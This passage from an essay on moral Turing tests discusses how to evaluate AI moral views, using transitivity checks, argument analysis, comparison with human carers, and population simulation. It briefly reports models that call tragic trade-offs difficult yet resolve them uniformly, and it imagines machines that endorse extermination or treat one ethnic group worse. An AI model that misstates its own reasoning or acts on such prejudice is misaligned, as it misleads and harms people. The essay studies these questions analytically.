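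The prejudiced landlord machine from the comparative test could do well on several of these. It might identify that the applicant can pay, that the neighbors object, and that there is no information about whether the applicant has anywhere else to live. Its main fault is that it gives more weight to the neighbors' dislike than to the applicant's need for a home. To mark it down for this, the evaluators need an opinion about the correct weights. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Kilov and colleagues use ethicists' answers as their baseline, so the result depends on the ethicists.

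Moor's Ethical Competence Test has a similar requirement. As Antipov describes it, evaluators avoid moral paradoxes and yes-or-no choices, and rate the machine's responses on a scale from less preferable to more ethical. This is more precise than a pass or fail, but someone has to decide where each answer belongs on the scale.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to avoid a human baseline by measuring structural conditions before anyone chooses the values a model should have. A simple one is transitivity. If a respondent ranks honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above obedience, it should also rank honesty above obedience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests language models for transitivity using the probabilities they assign to answers.

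Such a test can expose a respondent that has no settled ranking. A respondent that flips a coin for each pair of values will rank three values consistently 75% of the time, but will rank six values, which form 15 pairs, consistently only about 2% of the time.

A fanatic can easily pass a test of how values are structured. If a machine ranks racial purity above loyalty, loyalty above honesty, and purity above honesty, its ranking is transitive. An ordinary person who hesitates between honesty and kindness may do worse. This is not a fault in such a test, but the test cannot replace a moral judgment about the values themselves.

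*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* comes closer to excluding hateful views without choosing a moral theory. It sorts a model's arguments by type and challenges each one with the critical questions for that type. A facsimile should fail when someone questions its individual steps.

Many hateful arguments should fail as well, because they rest on false claims. If a machine's argument is that a town must expel a minority because its members bring disease, the evaluator can ask for evidence. But Hare's fanatic relies on an ideal and makes no factual claim to refute. Jonathan Edwards could have answered questions about every step of his argument for eternal punishment, and someone would still have had to object that the conclusion was monstrous.

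Haas and colleagues recognize that choosing a standard is difficult. Moral standards vary across domains and cultures, and UAB Reporter describes this pluralism as the one challenge in their paper that no clever test can solve. The researchers suggest that the world may need a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Like a panel of local judges, an evaluation built on local opinion could count a common prejudice as competence.

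### Finding answers that no human group would give

An imitation test can still help answer questions about how closely a machine resembles humans, even if passing isn't evidence that the machine is good. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a University of Cambridge center for AI research, reports that AI researchers largely abandoned Turing's original test as a formal benchmark years ago. It also describes an article in *Science* that calls for evaluating AI by something other than whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

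One such question is whether a machine's moral outlook is alien. Harvard's Ash Center describes an experiment on tragic trade-offs, in which every option sacrifices something important. The models reported that the choices were difficult but resolved them almost uniformly, and the researchers described the models as "shedding crocodile tears." In earlier research, people who were genuinely undecided chose roughly at random.

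Each of the models' answers could have come from a person, so the oddity appears only when an evaluator collects many of them. Suppose a machine always chooses the first of two options and people split evenly. A judge who doesn't know the machine's habits and sees one answer from each can only guess which is the machine's. But if the judge sees ten answers from separate conversations with the machine and ten from different people, only the machine's will almost always be unanimous, because ten people would all agree by chance only once in 512 times.

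To use the test in this way, an evaluator needs repeated answers to the same questions, answers that are similar in style, and a varied group of comparators, so that people with unusual views don't count as aliens. Someone then has to review the answers the judges flag, because an alien answer may be harmless or even an improvement. For example, a hospital might prefer a machine that treats identical cases identically. The check will miss hateful answers that enough people would give, so the evaluator has to look for those separately.

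### Checking a machine with one job

Antipov, citing Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, thinks the test can be useful for devices built for specific circumstances, such as PARO, a robot seal used in elderly care. The comparative version suits this purpose best, because a care home wants a robot to behave at least as well as its staff, and it doesn't matter if people can tell it's a robot.

A patient with dementia might ask a talking companion robot when her husband is coming, although he died years ago. The robot could tell her the truth, change the subject, or ask her to talk about him. Judges could compare how the robot and experienced carers behave over 50 visits, and say which behaved worse.

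The care home would have to choose carers who are good at the job, since it would prove little if the robot matched careless ones. The visits would have to cover the situations the robot will meet. Questions about extermination would rarely come up, but prejudice could take another form, such as shorter conversations with patients from one ethnic group. Judges would notice this only if the experimenter showed them how the robot treated different patients. Passing would not be a reason to let the robot give advice on anything else.

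### Representing a population

Researchers may also want a model to stand in for the people they would otherwise survey. The mimic, which endorses extermination as often as people do, is the best machine for this purpose. The decent machine would make the population look more tolerant than it is. An imitation test suits this use because it rewards resemblance to people, including their hateful views.

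Using judges is an inefficient way to find out whether a machine underrepresents a view. In the population where 2% of people endorse extermination, researchers would need the roughly 15,000 judgments calculated earlier to show that judges can tell the decent machine from people. They could instead collect 400 human answers and 400 from the machine and count the endorsements, which would give them about an 80% chance of showing that the machine underrepresents the view.

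The human answers must come from a random sample of the population, not from volunteers or from students whose answers somebody has screened. The model also has to combine views as real people do. If opponents of immigration in the population tend to be religious, the simulated opponents should tend to be religious too, even though the overall percentages would be correct without this.

The model should also respond to changes in a question as people do. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Garcia and colleagues reported that in morally complex dilemmas, both people and models tended to reject sacrificing one person to save several, but the models were more sensitive to whether the dilemma was personal. A researcher who checked only the overall tendency would miss this difference.

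A model that accurately represents a population's moral views will sometimes produce arguments for extermination, so nobody should use it unchanged as an adviser. Researchers would have to keep the simulated respondents separate from any public product whose answers are presented as its own.

### Studying what people take to be human

An experimenter can also use the test to study the judges. Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. People who mistake a machine for a person may still trust it, argue with it or fear it, so an experimenter studying these reactions can learn as much from a wrong guess as from a correct one.

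Estrada proposes a related use for Turing's original game, which he distinguishes from the Moral Turing Test. He argues that a machine that goes undetected under questioning shows a minimal degree of alignment with human norms, such as those of conversation. The extremist machine could meet this standard by answering the question, staying on the subject and letting the judge speak. Its success would show which conversational habits people expect from one another, but not whether they should accept its views.

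Repugnant answers would be especially useful in studies of how judges decide whether a person or a machine wrote a message. Members of a persecuted minority might more readily believe that a person wrote a hateful message, because they have received such messages from people. Others might prefer to blame a machine. The results would matter to moderators deciding whether to warn users about hateful bots, and to people who want to know how easily such bots could make a movement look larger than it is.

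The experimenter would have to assign answers to judges at random and vary one feature at a time, such as anger. Half the judges should say who wrote an answer before they say whether they agree with it, and the other half should do the reverse, because the first response may influence the second. Judges should know that they are taking part in a study and may read hateful material.

Any result would describe the study's judges at the time they were tested. Judges who take an insult as proof of a human author may stop doing so after meeting a chatbot that insults people. Experimenters would therefore have to repeat the study as people's experience of machines changed.
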